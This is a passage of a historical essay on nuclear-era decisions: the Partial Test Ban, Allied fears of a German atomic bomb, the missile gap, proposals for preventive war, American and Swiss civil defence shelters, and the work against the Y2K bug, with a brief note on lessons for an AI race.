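The Partial Test Ban required much less of the great powers than a world government would have. An explosion in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris that the wind carries across borders, so each country could detect violations with its own aircraft and instruments, and Khrushchev did not have to admit inspectors. Both sides gained from less fallout and a calmer relationship, and neither had to trust the other with its security. The treaty would also have been worthwhile even if no further agreement had followed, because children would have absorbed less strontium-90.

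However, the terms that made the treaty acceptable also kept it from slowing the arms race. The superpowers moved their tests underground, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on continued testing. France and China did not sign, and together they exploded more than 70 further bombs in the atmosphere. By the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads, roughly twice as many as in 1963. The treaty may also have weakened the movement that had demanded it. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* lists exhaustion, the Vietnam War and the reassurance the treaty gave among the reasons the movement declined from the mid-1960s.

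Holding out for a complete ban in 1963 would probably have failed, because Khrushchev would not accept enough inspectors to satisfy the US Senate. The leaders would have gone on testing in the open air while they argued, so the partial treaty was probably not a bad bargain. Negotiators did not finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and the Senate rejected it three years later.

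## When did fear of losing a decisive race lead people wrong?

Many of the scientists who later tried to slow the arms race had helped build the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. But by the summer of 1942, Germany had decided not to attempt one on an industrial scale. In the late 1950s, American officials feared a Soviet lead in long-range missiles, but in mid-1961 the Soviet Union had only four launchers for them. Both fears were reasonable at first, but the programmes they led to continued after most of the reasons for fear had gone.

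### What Einstein and Szilard asked for

The *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939) told President Roosevelt that physicists would probably soon achieve a nuclear chain reaction. It said a powerful new bomb was "conceivable", though much less certain, and might be too heavy for an aircraft. Its evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments.

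They suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, look for uranium ore and find money for experiments, perhaps from private donors. They did not ask for a crash programme, and these cheap steps were easy to justify even though the threat was so uncertain.

The letter also had less effect than its fame suggests. It was dated 2 August, but Roosevelt did not receive it until October (Library of Congress, 2020). Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how the American effort then stalled in a badly run committee. Its head filed away a report of the latest British results without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and helped persuade American colleagues to push for a bomb. The United States spent about $15 million on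 the project in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

### What Germany was doing

The early fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first was reasonable. German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and the German army set up a research programme soon after the war began. Many scientists believed that Germany might have a two-year lead, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Allies also knew that the Germans were collecting heavy water, and The New York Review of Books notes that nobody could think of a use for it except to produce a chain reaction. The historian Mark Walker judges that the German and American projects achieved similar results until the summer of 1942.

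PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* places the turning point in the winter of 1941–42, when the war had become one of attrition and the German army asked its scientists how soon they could build a bomb. They replied that a bomb was possible in principle but would need enormous resources and could not be built soon. The army then limited the work to laboratories. Germany's spending on rockets, meanwhile, was on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

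In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats this meeting as the moment Germany gave up on building one, though the army had made the main choice months earlier. Speer later recalled, in a statement quoted by the Nuclear Museum, that preparing for production would have taken at least two years even with the fullest support. Walker explains that Heisenberg kept his research funding partly by arguing that the Americans were probably working on the same thing.

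According to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Go Off*, Heisenberg estimated that the German project cost about a thousandth of the American one. He had a reputation to protect, but historians agree the effort was small. In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book, Reed (2025) concludes that the Germans came "nowhere close" to a weapon.

American fears peaked just as Germany was giving up the race. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme, and assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own and that their government would draw the same conclusion from the physics as the American government had. He was roughly right about the scientists but wrong about the government.

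### Why almost nobody left

Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that Paul Rosbaud, a British spy in Berlin, learned of Germany's decision in June 1942. This popular account is weak evidence, and it is unclear what reached the Americans. But by the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no progress. British agents could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need.

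General Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not rule one out while any definite possibility remained. In November 1944 an American mission following the Allied armies reached Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found a large collection of papers there, according to HistoryNet. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves was apparently not fully convinced until spring 1945, when the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials.

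His caution was a sensible reason to keep looking for evidence. But as a basis for deciding whether to continue the project, it would almost always have favored continuing, because nobody could rule out every possibility before Germany surrendered.

Joseph Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project only to deter Hitler. In an essay quoted in *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005), he recalled that he had never envisaged using the bomb, even against Germany. Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account* that Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked but stayed because, according to a later recollection in *Joseph Rotblat*, a study of his life, he still feared the Germans might find a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

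He seems to have been the only scientist who resigned for this reason. Rotblat offered several explanations for why his colleagues stayed:

- Many wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test.
- Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan.
- Some agreed with him but feared for their careers.
- Most, in his view, were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

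This is one man's account, written forty years later, and he was not a neutral judge of those who stayed. But it shows why a project may continue after its original reason is gone. By 1944 the members of this one had other reasons to continue, including some that nobody could have given for starting it in 1939.

The project's security officers also made it hard for dissent to spread. They produced a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed the accusations were false, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, and he agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

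The strongest argument for continuing work on the bomb was that the war with Japan was still killing large numbers of people. That might have been reason enough, but it was different from the argument for deterrence. A bomb meant to deter another nuclear power need never explode, and Japan had no bomb to deter. Scientists could also respond honestly without leaving the project. In July 1945, Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first received detailed surrender terms and refused them, but by then they had little influence over the decision.

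### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November a panel under H. Rowan Gaither, who chaired the board of the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, reported to President Eisenhower that the danger might become critical by 1959 or early 1960. The Gaither Report recommended building fallout shelters nationwide and raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600.

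The panel worried most that a surprise missile attack might destroy American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate and the Soviet Union free to attack or make demands. Khrushchev encouraged the idea, announcing in February 1959 that his country had "organized the mass production" of these missiles. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study by Bird and Bird, shows that the agency's analysts accepted his claim as fact.

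The table compares intelligence agencies' forecasts from late 1959 with those from September 1961 and with the launcher count analysts later established. The 1961 forecasts come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Most agencies, 1959 | Air Force, 1959 | Most agencies, September 1961 | Air Force, September 1961 | Actual |
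|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (in September) | About 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | About 100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | About 250 | 91 |

The Air Force would have received much of the money for new American missiles, and it produced the highest long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles. The Army and Navy estimated far fewer, but they were competing for the same budget, so their accuracy doesn't prove they were less biased.

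Analysts had reasons to doubt that the Soviet Union had a large missile force before they had good photographs. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts found that the Soviet Union had tested only 15 ICBMs since the previous November, not the 20 to 30 they had expected. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a force of 500 might need as many as half a million construction workers. By April 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected sites and could not confirm any operational site outside the test range.

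When the agencies revised their assumptions, senators suspected a political trick. In January 1960 Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic Senate majority leader, demanded that CIA director Allen Dulles explain why he had changed the "yardstick". The Eisenhower administration stood to benefit if there was no missile gap, so its opponents had some reason to be suspicious. But their suspicion also made it politically damaging to correct the estimates.

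### What the satellites showed

The U-2, a high-flying American spy plane, could photograph only small parts of the Soviet Union at a time. In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights over the country. By September 1961 analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviet Union was most likely to put ICBMs.

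This was enough to rule out a large force, but not a small one. The analysts thought a typical new launch complex had eight launchers, so 200 launchers would need 25 complexes. If satellites covered half the territory and complexes were scattered at random, the chance of missing all 25 would be about 1 in 34 million, but the chance of missing two would be 1 in 4. Soviet planners did not place their sites at random, so the real chance of missing them was higher, but hiding hundreds of launchers would still have been extremely difficult. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, had also reported that spring that Khrushchev was bluffing.

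The analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBM, which was too cumbersome, while developing a smaller one. They also found 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. The Air Force still insisted that the Soviets had about 50 ICBM launchers, partly because Soviet foreign policy was so aggressive. This reasoning made the estimate hard to correct, since Khrushchev could act aggressively while bluffing.

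The United States had about 40 ICBMs at the time, and the new estimate did not lead it to sharply cut the number it planned to build. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, White House adviser Carl Kaysen asked whether officials had planned too large a force because they had relied on an exaggerated estimate. At a meeting in November 1961, officials nevertheless set the number of ICBMs at 1,200. The United States eventually deployed 1,054.

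Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, acknowledged in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. He still defended the decision because in 1961 nobody could know how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. That uncertainty was a fair reason to keep some margin, since analysts still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs. But the latest forecast gave the Soviet Union at most 125 launchers by mid-1963, so the uncertainty does little to justify a force almost ten times as large.

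### Attack before the monopoly ends

In the late 1940s the Soviet Union really was trying to build an atomic bomb, and some people argued that the United States should use its monopoly before losing it. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the American bomb and helped to found game theory, favoured a preventive war, which a country starts because it expects to be in a worse position to fight later. According to his 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, he said in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He thought war with the Soviet Union was inevitable.

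In 1946 the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States and its allies form a confederation to control atomic weapons and give the Soviet Union an ultimatum to join, even at the risk of war. In a talk at Westminster School in 1948 he set out three possibilities: a war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a far more destructive one afterwards, or submission. Newspapers reported that he had called for an immediate attack. In 1953 he called the charge that he had supported preventive war a communist invention, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had supported it and said he did not repent.

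Scholars disagree about Russell's position. Ray Perkins and David Blitz argue that he wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war, not attack it unprovoked, and hoped it would give way. His biographer Ronald Clark gave more weight to the evidence that Russell supported war, and the philosopher Douglas Lackey questioned how much that distinction excuses him. Perkins and Blitz describe most of Russell's public statements accurately. But in a private letter of May 1948, Russell wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. If he expected them to refuse an ultimatum, then proposing one was in practice proposing war. Russell said in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

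Whether a preventive war saves lives depends on how likely a later war is, how many people each war would kill, and how much attacking now reduces the chance of the later one. Suppose a war now would kill 10 million people, a later war would kill 100 million, and attacking now would halve the chance of the later war. Attacking would save lives on average only if the later war were more than 20% likely. The answer looked obvious to von Neumann because he was nearly certain a later war would come, but nobody had good evidence for that certainty. It was also unclear whether an attack would work. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet armies could still have advanced into western Europe.

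The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three months later. Russell had feared that war or submission would follow, but neither did. Von Neumann and Russell were right about the race but wrong about what would happen if the United States lost its monopoly.

### Should people check before they race?

Some people who worry about an AI race have concluded from the German bomb and the missile gap that no one should start racing without high confidence that a rival already is. The missile gap supports this rule fairly well. The United States already had a large bomber force, and satellites were about to provide much better information, so waiting before ordering hundreds of extra missiles would have carried limited risk.

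The rule is too demanding for the German case. Roosevelt approved a larger atomic effort in October 1941, before the German army had decided whether to pursue a bomb, so even a perfect spy could have reported only that the Germans were undecided. If Germany had then chosen to build a bomb, Allies who had waited for proof might have faced Hitler without one. A small chance of that was enough to justify starting.

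But the Allies did not have to decide everything in 1941. About 99% of the American money was spent in the project's last three years, after Germany had decided to keep its own work at laboratory scale. Intelligence about Germany was therefore still very useful after the project began, and a government could have reviewed the project's purpose before each large increase in spending. Investigation can also give false comfort, as Groves's mistaken forecast of the Soviet bomb showed. This is another reason to start with modest research and keep checking.

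A forum post, *Remembering Joseph Rotblat (born on this day in 1908)*, recommends that before people join a major project, they write down why they are joining and what would make them leave. This would make it harder to replace one justification with another without noticing. It would have helped less at Los Alamos, where most scientists did not see the intelligence about Germany. A physicist who had promised to leave if the Germans stopped working on a bomb would have depended on Groves, who wanted him to stay, to tell him they had stopped.

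## Did Cold War civil defence protect anyone?

President Eisenhower rejected the Gaither panel's proposal to spend $25 billion on nationwide fallout shelters. President Kennedy began a cheaper programme in 1961, but Congress refused most of the money that presidents requested for shelters. The Soviet Union never attacked, so American shelters were never tested in a nuclear attack. Officials calculated that the shelters would have saved millions of people from fallout, but they offered little protection from nearby blast and fire.

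### New weapons and old plans

President Truman created the Federal Civil Defense Administration in December 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test and the outbreak of war in Korea. The next year it helped make *Duck and Cover*, a film in which a cartoon turtle named Bert urged schoolchildren to find shelter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014). The advice made sense for people far enough from an explosion to survive the blast but close enough to be injured by flying glass. In 2013 a meteor exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and a teacher who remembered Cold War drills told her 44 pupils to get under their desks. Flying glass cut her badly, but none of the children were cut.

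Ducking could not save people close to an explosion, so the agency also wanted blast shelters in the cities most likely to be attacked. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how new weapons repeatedly made the plans obsolete, in a chapter on civil defence reproduced by Atomic Archive. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen weapon. Such bombs could destroy so much of a city that modest shelters inside it would be useless. Val Peterson, Eisenhower's civil defence chief, therefore planned to evacuate cities in the hours between the first radar warning and the bombers' arrival.

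Within a year, the American test that contaminated the *Lucky Dragon* had shown that fallout could kill people across thousands of square miles. Evacuees would now need shelter in the countryside as well, and nobody could predict where the wind would carry the fallout. Under one plan, they would have dug trenches beside the highways and covered them with tarpaper. The administration still kept to evacuation through 1955, according to *American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard, 1986), a history by a government civil defence planner. Long-range missiles then left too little time to evacuate. By 1964 planners assumed that the first targets would get no more than 15 minutes' warning.

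### Kennedy's insurance

President Kennedy promised less from civil defence than planners under earlier presidents had. In May 1961 he told Congress that it could not deter an attack or guarantee protection from blast. He recommended it in case of an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accident, calling it "insurance we trust will never be needed". Under his plan, the government would identify fallout shelters in existing buildings, stock them with food and water, and encourage the construction of more.

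In July, during the crisis over Berlin, Kennedy urged families to prepare as well. Forty manufacturers were soon selling home shelters, some for more than $4,000, about the median American income. People argued about whether they could shoot neighbours who tried to get in, and one man near Chicago told Time he would mount a machine gun at the hatch. Kennedy later said he wished he had never raised the subject. But few people built shelters. One estimate puts the number of home shelters in 1965 at 200,000, or one for every 266 households.

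Congress gave Kennedy everything he asked for in 1961 but then lost interest. The table's figures for 1962 to 1970 come from *Activities and Status of Civil Defense in the United States* (1971), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. The rest come from Blanchard, who gives a lower figure for the 1963 request, $695 million.

| Fiscal year | President | Requested (millions) | Granted (millions) |
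|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Truman | $403 | $32 |
| 1962 | Kennedy | $208 | $208 |
| 1963 | Kennedy | $757 | $128 |
| 1965 | Johnson | $358 | $105 |
| 1970 | Nixon | $77 | $71 |
| 1983 | Reagan | $252 | $148 |
| 1984 | Reagan | $253 | $169 |

By 1970, civil defence received about a thousandth of the defence budget. Officials had learned to ask for less, which is the only reason Congress looks generous that year compared with their requests.

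The planners were partly to blame. Truman's officials asked for $250 million for shelters three years running and could not explain what the money would buy or how many lives it would save. Their director, Millard Caldwell, guessed that a comprehensive system would cost $300 billion, and opponents treated this as the price of a merely adequate one. Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the money, did not think shelters worked. He liked to repeat a Hamburg mayor's opinion that the best place to be during the wartime bombing had been outdoors. In 1963 he announced, "We're not building any fallout shelters, period."

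That year the House did pass a bill to help hospitals, schools and other non-profit institutions pay for shelters. It died in the Senate in March 1964, when President Johnson's administration would not say clearly that it wanted the programme. From then on the Office of Civil Defense, which ran the shelter programme from the Pentagon, could only find, label and stock space in buildings that others had put up.

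*Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe 1981) concludes that three decades of effort had produced only a "marginal" programme, mainly because presidents and Congress neglected it. Yoshpe and Blanchard both wrote for the government's emergency agency, which wanted the funding, so they had reason to blame the people who refused it. *Armageddon Insurance* (Geist 2019), a history based on American, Russian and Ukrainian archives, instead blames struggles between institutions pursuing their own interests. Neglect explains why the country had so few purpose-built shelters, but more money in 1951 would have bought blast shelters that hydrogen bombs made largely obsolete within a few years.

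### What a shelter can and cannot do

Fallout gives off gamma rays, which a thick enough layer of any material will weaken. A shelter's protection factor is the dose a person would receive outside divided by the dose inside. From 1962 a public shelter needed a factor of at least 40. If fallout would give an unprotected person 3,000 rem (a unit of radiation dose) over a few days, someone who stayed in a shelter with a factor of 40 would receive 3,000 ÷ 40 = 75 rem. According to GAO, a dose above 300 roentgens (about 300 rem for gamma rays) over a few days causes sickness and possibly death, and 1,000 roentgens is certain to kill. The shelter would therefore reduce a fatal dose to one that almost anyone would survive.

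The next table gives the dose at other levels of protection. Its last column shows the Office of Civil Defense's estimates for a large hypothetical attack, counting only people who had survived the blast and heat.

| Protection factor | Dose inside, if 3,000 rem outside | Share who would survive the fallout |
|---|---|---|
| No shelter | 3,000 rem | 46% |
| 15 | 200 rem | 90% |
| 20 | 150 rem | 93% |
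| 40 | 75 rem | 97% |

Any reasonable shelter provides most of the benefit, but the government normally stocked only shelters with a protection factor of 40 or more. A survey of homes in 26 states and Washington, D.C., found 1.8 million spaces that met this standard and 28 million with factors from 20 to 39. GAO sensibly recommended stocking the best shelter available in each place, whatever its factor.

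People could also improve a shelter cheaply. According to OTA's discussion of fallout shelters, reproduced by Atomic Archive, an average basement cuts the radiation dose by a factor of 10, and piling 18 inches of earth against the windows and exposed walls cuts it by another factor of 10. But a family would have to finish digging before the fallout arrived, and a cubic yard of earth weighs about 2,700 pounds. Few homes in the South and West had basements.

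The calculation also assumes that people stay inside. GAO describes a place where radiation falls from 1,000 roentgens an hour three and a half hours after an explosion to 100 an hour after a day. By the usual rule of decay, it would be about 10 after a week. An hour outside on the first day could kill someone whom the shelter would have saved, but an hour outside a week later would do much less harm. Some people would have to stay inside for two weeks or more, with enough food, water and ventilation. Such a stay is at least possible, since 103 members of Mrs Shepard's church spent 42 days underground waiting for a war.

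A shelter with a radiation protection factor of 40 offers no comparable protection against nearby blast and fire. A basement can block most gamma rays and still collapse when the blast wave hits the building above. A ten-megaton bomb would completely destroy about 50 square miles. Stronger shelters could save people towards the edge of the damage, but even the best would fail under a direct hit. According to OTA's section on blast shelters, at Atomic Archive, a large fire could draw the oxygen out of a shelter, and rubble could stay intolerably hot for days. The mayor of Hamburg had seen a city burn this way, so his advice was reasonable for people in a firestorm, but it would have been fatal for people downwind of a nuclear explosion, who needed to be indoors.

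By June 1970 surveyors had identified shelter space for 195 million people, nearly the whole population, and officials had stocked enough of it for 103 million. These totals were misleading because most of the space was in large downtown buildings. Major cities had 2.5 spaces per resident, while the rest of the country had fewer than 0.4. People outside the target areas, who could benefit most from fallout protection, therefore had the least. GAO wanted the Office of Civil Defense to set priorities according to likely targets. The office replied that the wind could carry fallout anywhere, which was true but did not justify ignoring the risk of blast downtown.

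### Crisis relocation

In the 1970s the government stopped stocking shelters, and the existing supplies expired. Officials returned to evacuation, but now planned to move people during a crisis, days before an attack, because there would be no time once missiles were launched. They called this crisis relocation. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger gave two reasons for starting work on it in 1975: it would reduce deaths, and it would let the United States respond in kind if the Soviet Union emptied its own cities to intimidate it. President Carter made relocation part of national policy in 1978, and in 1982 President Reagan proposed a seven-year programme costing $4.2 billion.

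According to OTA's account of evacuation, on Atomic Archive, relocation would save many lives only if people had time to find or build shelters where they went, and if the enemy attacked the cities they had left rather than the places they had gone to. The American plans did not come close to ensuring the first condition. As late as 1990, 45,400 residents of Fairfax County, near Washington, were to drive five hours to Greenbrier County, West Virginia. They would have more than doubled its population and were supposed to bring their own tents, food and medicine.

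Moving millions of people out of cities could also make a crisis worse, because the other side might take it as preparation for an attack. In 1966 some of civil defence's strongest supporters, including Edward Teller, warned President Johnson that emergency measures might seem "too provocative or too alarming" to use in a fast-moving crisis. A shelter already in place carries less of this risk, since nobody has to do anything visible until the attack begins.

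In 1982 a House committee said it wanted a stronger civil defence effort but did not believe crisis relocation would work. T. K. Jones, a Pentagon official, had not helped the case that year when he said people could survive by digging holes and covering them with doors and three feet of earth. "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it," he said. Earth does stop gamma rays, but nobody in a hole near a target would survive.

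### How many people might shelters have saved?

Pentagon estimates reported by GAO assumed a large Soviet attack in 1975 on a population of 226 million. Without civil defence, 104 million people would die, about half of them from fallout. The shelters identified by the start of 1969 would save between 18 and 30 million people. Further surveys, and portable ventilators that would let more people use basements, would raise the number saved to 41 million, at about $26 for each life saved.

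That price applies only if the attack happens. If the chance of an attack during the shelters' useful life were 1%, each life saved would cost $2,600 on average. If only a tenth of the predicted survivors lived, this would rise to $26,000. That would still have been cheap for a safety measure, so the case for basic fallout shelter does not depend on war being likely or on the Pentagon's estimates being exact. Subsidising extra shelters in new buildings would have cost much more per life. The Office of Civil Defense calculated that the whole programme, including these subsidies, would cost $44 for each life saved. But the subsidies would add $1.1 billion to save another 8 million people, or about $138 each.

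GAO judged that the existing programme had "a substantial lifesaving capability". Eight years later, OTA wrote that "no one at all thinks that the United States has an effective civil defense." Some of the difference reflects what happened in between, because shelters without water cannot keep people alive for two weeks. GAO was also reporting only how many people would survive the attack and its fallout, while OTA considered what they would live on afterwards. OTA thought tens of millions more might die in the following months and years, as stocks ran out before farms and factories recovered. In 1983 scientists added that smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests far away. They still disagree about how severe this would be, but two weeks of supplies would not make up for a lost harvest.

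The Pentagon's figures are therefore best read as estimates of how many people shelters might have kept alive for the first few weeks. Even those estimates depend on untested assumptions about warning, panic, weather and Soviet targets.

### Did shelters make war more likely?

Supporters saw civil defence as cheap insurance for people who would survive the blast but might die of fallout. Some also argued that it strengthened deterrence by making American threats to retaliate more believable. Critics replied that it gave people false reassurance, and that leaders who thought their country could survive a nuclear war might be more willing to risk one. OTA's introduction to civil defence, on Atomic Archive, presents both views without endorsing either.

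Whether shelters would reduce expected deaths depends on how many lives they would save in a nuclear war and how much they would raise the chance of one. If they cut deaths from 104 million to 78 million, which is within the Pentagon's range, they would reduce expected deaths unless they raised the chance of war by more than a third, for example from 3% to above 4%. If they saved only 5 million of the 104 million, an increase of about 5% in the chance of war, from 3% to 3.15%, would cancel the benefit. A programme would be most dangerous if leaders trusted it but it did not work, because it could make war more likely without saving lives.

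There is little sign that shelters made American leaders reckless. Kennedy, their leading promoter, also told Congress that they would not deter an attack, and he was cautious in the Cuban Missile Crisis. But the American programme was too small to be a good test. The critics had a stronger case after 1978, when Carter directed that civil defence should enhance deterrence and make it harder for the Soviet Union to coerce the United States. Once officials presented shelters and evacuation as part of nuclear strategy, the public had more reason to see them as preparation for fighting a war. In its closing note, available on Atomic Archive, OTA left open how civil defence would affect stability in a crisis and whether a large programme would make more than a marginal difference.

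### Switzerland's shelters

Switzerland built the shelters that American officials only proposed. Since the 1960s Swiss law has required owners to include shelters in new buildings or pay towards public ones. The country now has about 370,000 shelters, with room for roughly all nine million residents. Most are reinforced concrete rooms under houses and apartment blocks, with heavy doors and filtered air. They offer some protection from blast as well as fallout.

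The Swiss method of building shelters into new construction was slow but politically durable. OTA estimated that protecting American cities this way could take as long as 20 years, which is a long time for a politician who expects a war but manageable for a country that keeps the same rule for decades. Spreading the cost across many building projects meant the government did not have to win a large appropriation every year. In peacetime, families use the rooms as cellars and storerooms.

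Switzerland also had an easier problem. As a neutral country without nuclear weapons, it was more likely to receive fallout from a war between its neighbours than to be a main target, and nobody could plausibly accuse it of preparing to fight a nuclear war. Its shelters have not faced a nuclear attack either, and its larger projects were not always reliable. In Lucerne, engineers designed a pair of motorway tunnels to shelter 20,000 people. During an exercise in 1987, staff struggled to prepare them, and one of the doors would not close properly. The city later gave up most of the planned capacity. Small home shelters are probably more useful, since people can reach them quickly and one failure does not expose thousands.

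### What was left without a war

The main lasting benefit of civil defence in the United States was its use in ordinary disasters. A siren can warn of a tornado as well as a missile, and local officials who have practised an evacuation can use the experience in a flood. State governors had always been more interested in natural disasters than in nuclear war, and under President Nixon the government officially adopted "dual use", which allowed civil defence money to be spent on preparing for both. In 1979 President Carter merged civil defence with disaster relief and other emergency programmes in the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). In 1983, after Congress refused most of the increase in civil defence funding that President Reagan wanted, FEMA began to plan for all hazards together, from hurricanes and chemical spills to nuclear attack.

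But equipment for one disaster does not automatically help in another. When Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, FEMA's national security staff had resources that could have helped assess the damage and connect officials, but the government's response plan had no procedures for using them (Lucie, 2019, *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War*). The following year FEMA's new director, James Lee Witt, ended civil defence as a separate programme and turned the agency towards natural disasters. Public warning systems, plans to keep the government running and most of FEMA's regional structure survived.

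These benefits were real but do not justify the whole cost. The basements marked as shelters, and the crackers that expired in them, had little use outside a nuclear attack. The United States suffers hurricanes and floods every year, so it would probably have built a disaster agency without the Cold War, perhaps sooner and with better procedures.

The strongest evidence that Cold War shelters have protected people comes from Ukraine. After Russia invaded in 2022, residents of Kyiv slept in deep metro stations that Soviet engineers had designed to double as shelters, and civilians in Mariupol hid for weeks in bunkers under a Soviet-era steelworks. The bunkers were built for a nuclear war, but they probably saved many lives from shells and conventional bombs.

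Interest in civil defence has also revived in the United States. CNA, a research organisation that works for the government on defence and emergencies, argued that the country again faced threats to its own territory (CNA, 2025). In August 2026 it published a self-funded report, *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (Thomas, Shelton and colleagues, 2026). In the summary, CNA points out that national preparedness policy covers natural disasters, terrorism, pandemics and cyber incidents but has no distinct scenario for a military attack by another state. Domestic Preparedness' *A Sixth Framework* makes a similar complaint, and Brookings' *Why the US needs a total defense strategy based on resilience* calls for civil, military and private organisations to prepare together.

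So far this is mostly advocacy and planning. RAND's *Preparing the Homeland for Great-Power Conflict* (2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which California officials and federal agencies had to decide how to share scarce resources in a large domestic emergency. The officials would face the same decisions after a major earthquake, so they would have reason to practise even if they thought war very unlikely.

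## Was the work against the Y2K bug worth its cost?

Unlike America's fallout shelters, which were never tested in a nuclear war, preparations for the Y2K bug faced a test on a known date. On 1 January 2000, computers went wrong in hundreds of places, but most of the problems were small and engineers soon fixed them. By then Americans had spent about $100 billion on preparations. Critics argue that most of it was wasted, since countries and businesses that prepared far less seemed to fare just as well.

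### Two missing digits

In the 1960s computer memory was expensive, so programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of a year. In *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026), Zachary Loeb, a historian of technology, gives the example of a program that calculates the age of someone born in 1950 by subtracting 50 from the last two digits of the current year. In 1999 the answer was 99 − 50 = 49, but in 2000 it would be 00 − 50 = −50. It was very hard to predict which programs would keep working because they hardly used the date, which would store the wrong figure and corrupt a database, and which would stop working.

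Specialists had known about the fault for decades. Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned in 1971 that two-digit years called for "extreme caution", but national standards allowed them, and programmers went on using them after memory became cheap. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, recalls in *The Millennium Bug* (1999) working in 1986 for a British bank that was installing new accounting software. His manager pointed out that the software used two-digit years and would start to fail in 1999, first on 180-day deposits. The directors had already approved the plan, so the bank went ahead, and it later spent a great deal of money on repairs.

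Tests also showed that the danger was real. According to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*, an American missile-warning system malfunctioned in the early 1990s when engineers set its clocks forward to 1 January 2000.

### How the repairs worked

Engineers used the term remediation for finding and repairing faults in how systems handled dates. They first listed every program and machine an organisation used, which many organisations had never done. They then worked out which ones depended on dates, repaired the most important first, and made plans for those that might still fail.

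The Conversation describes two main ways to repair a program. The more thorough was to store years as four digits, which usually meant converting old records as well. The quicker was windowing, in which a program read 00 to 50, for example, as 2000 to 2050, and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. In 2000, the program would then correctly calculate the age of someone born in 1960 as 40, but someone born in 1950 would still come out as −50, because the program would read their birth year as 2050. Programmers had to choose a cut-off that suited their data, and two systems with different cut-offs could misread each other's dates.

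Engineers tested a repair by setting the clock forward and running ordinary jobs. A programmer quoted by InformIT did this on a separate "time machine" computer, so that a failure would not damage live records. Engineers also checked 29 February, because some programs did not treat 2000 as a leap year. Organisations that exchanged data then had to test their systems together, which took time. By mid-October 1999 the federal government had finished such tests for only 17 of 43 high-impact programmes, according to Route Fifty's *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (1999).

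The microchips embedded in lifts, medical devices and power stations were a harder problem. Engineers usually could not rewrite them, so they had to find and replace the faulty ones. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that people called this "the world's greatest Easter egg hunt".

### Engineers, officials and survivalists

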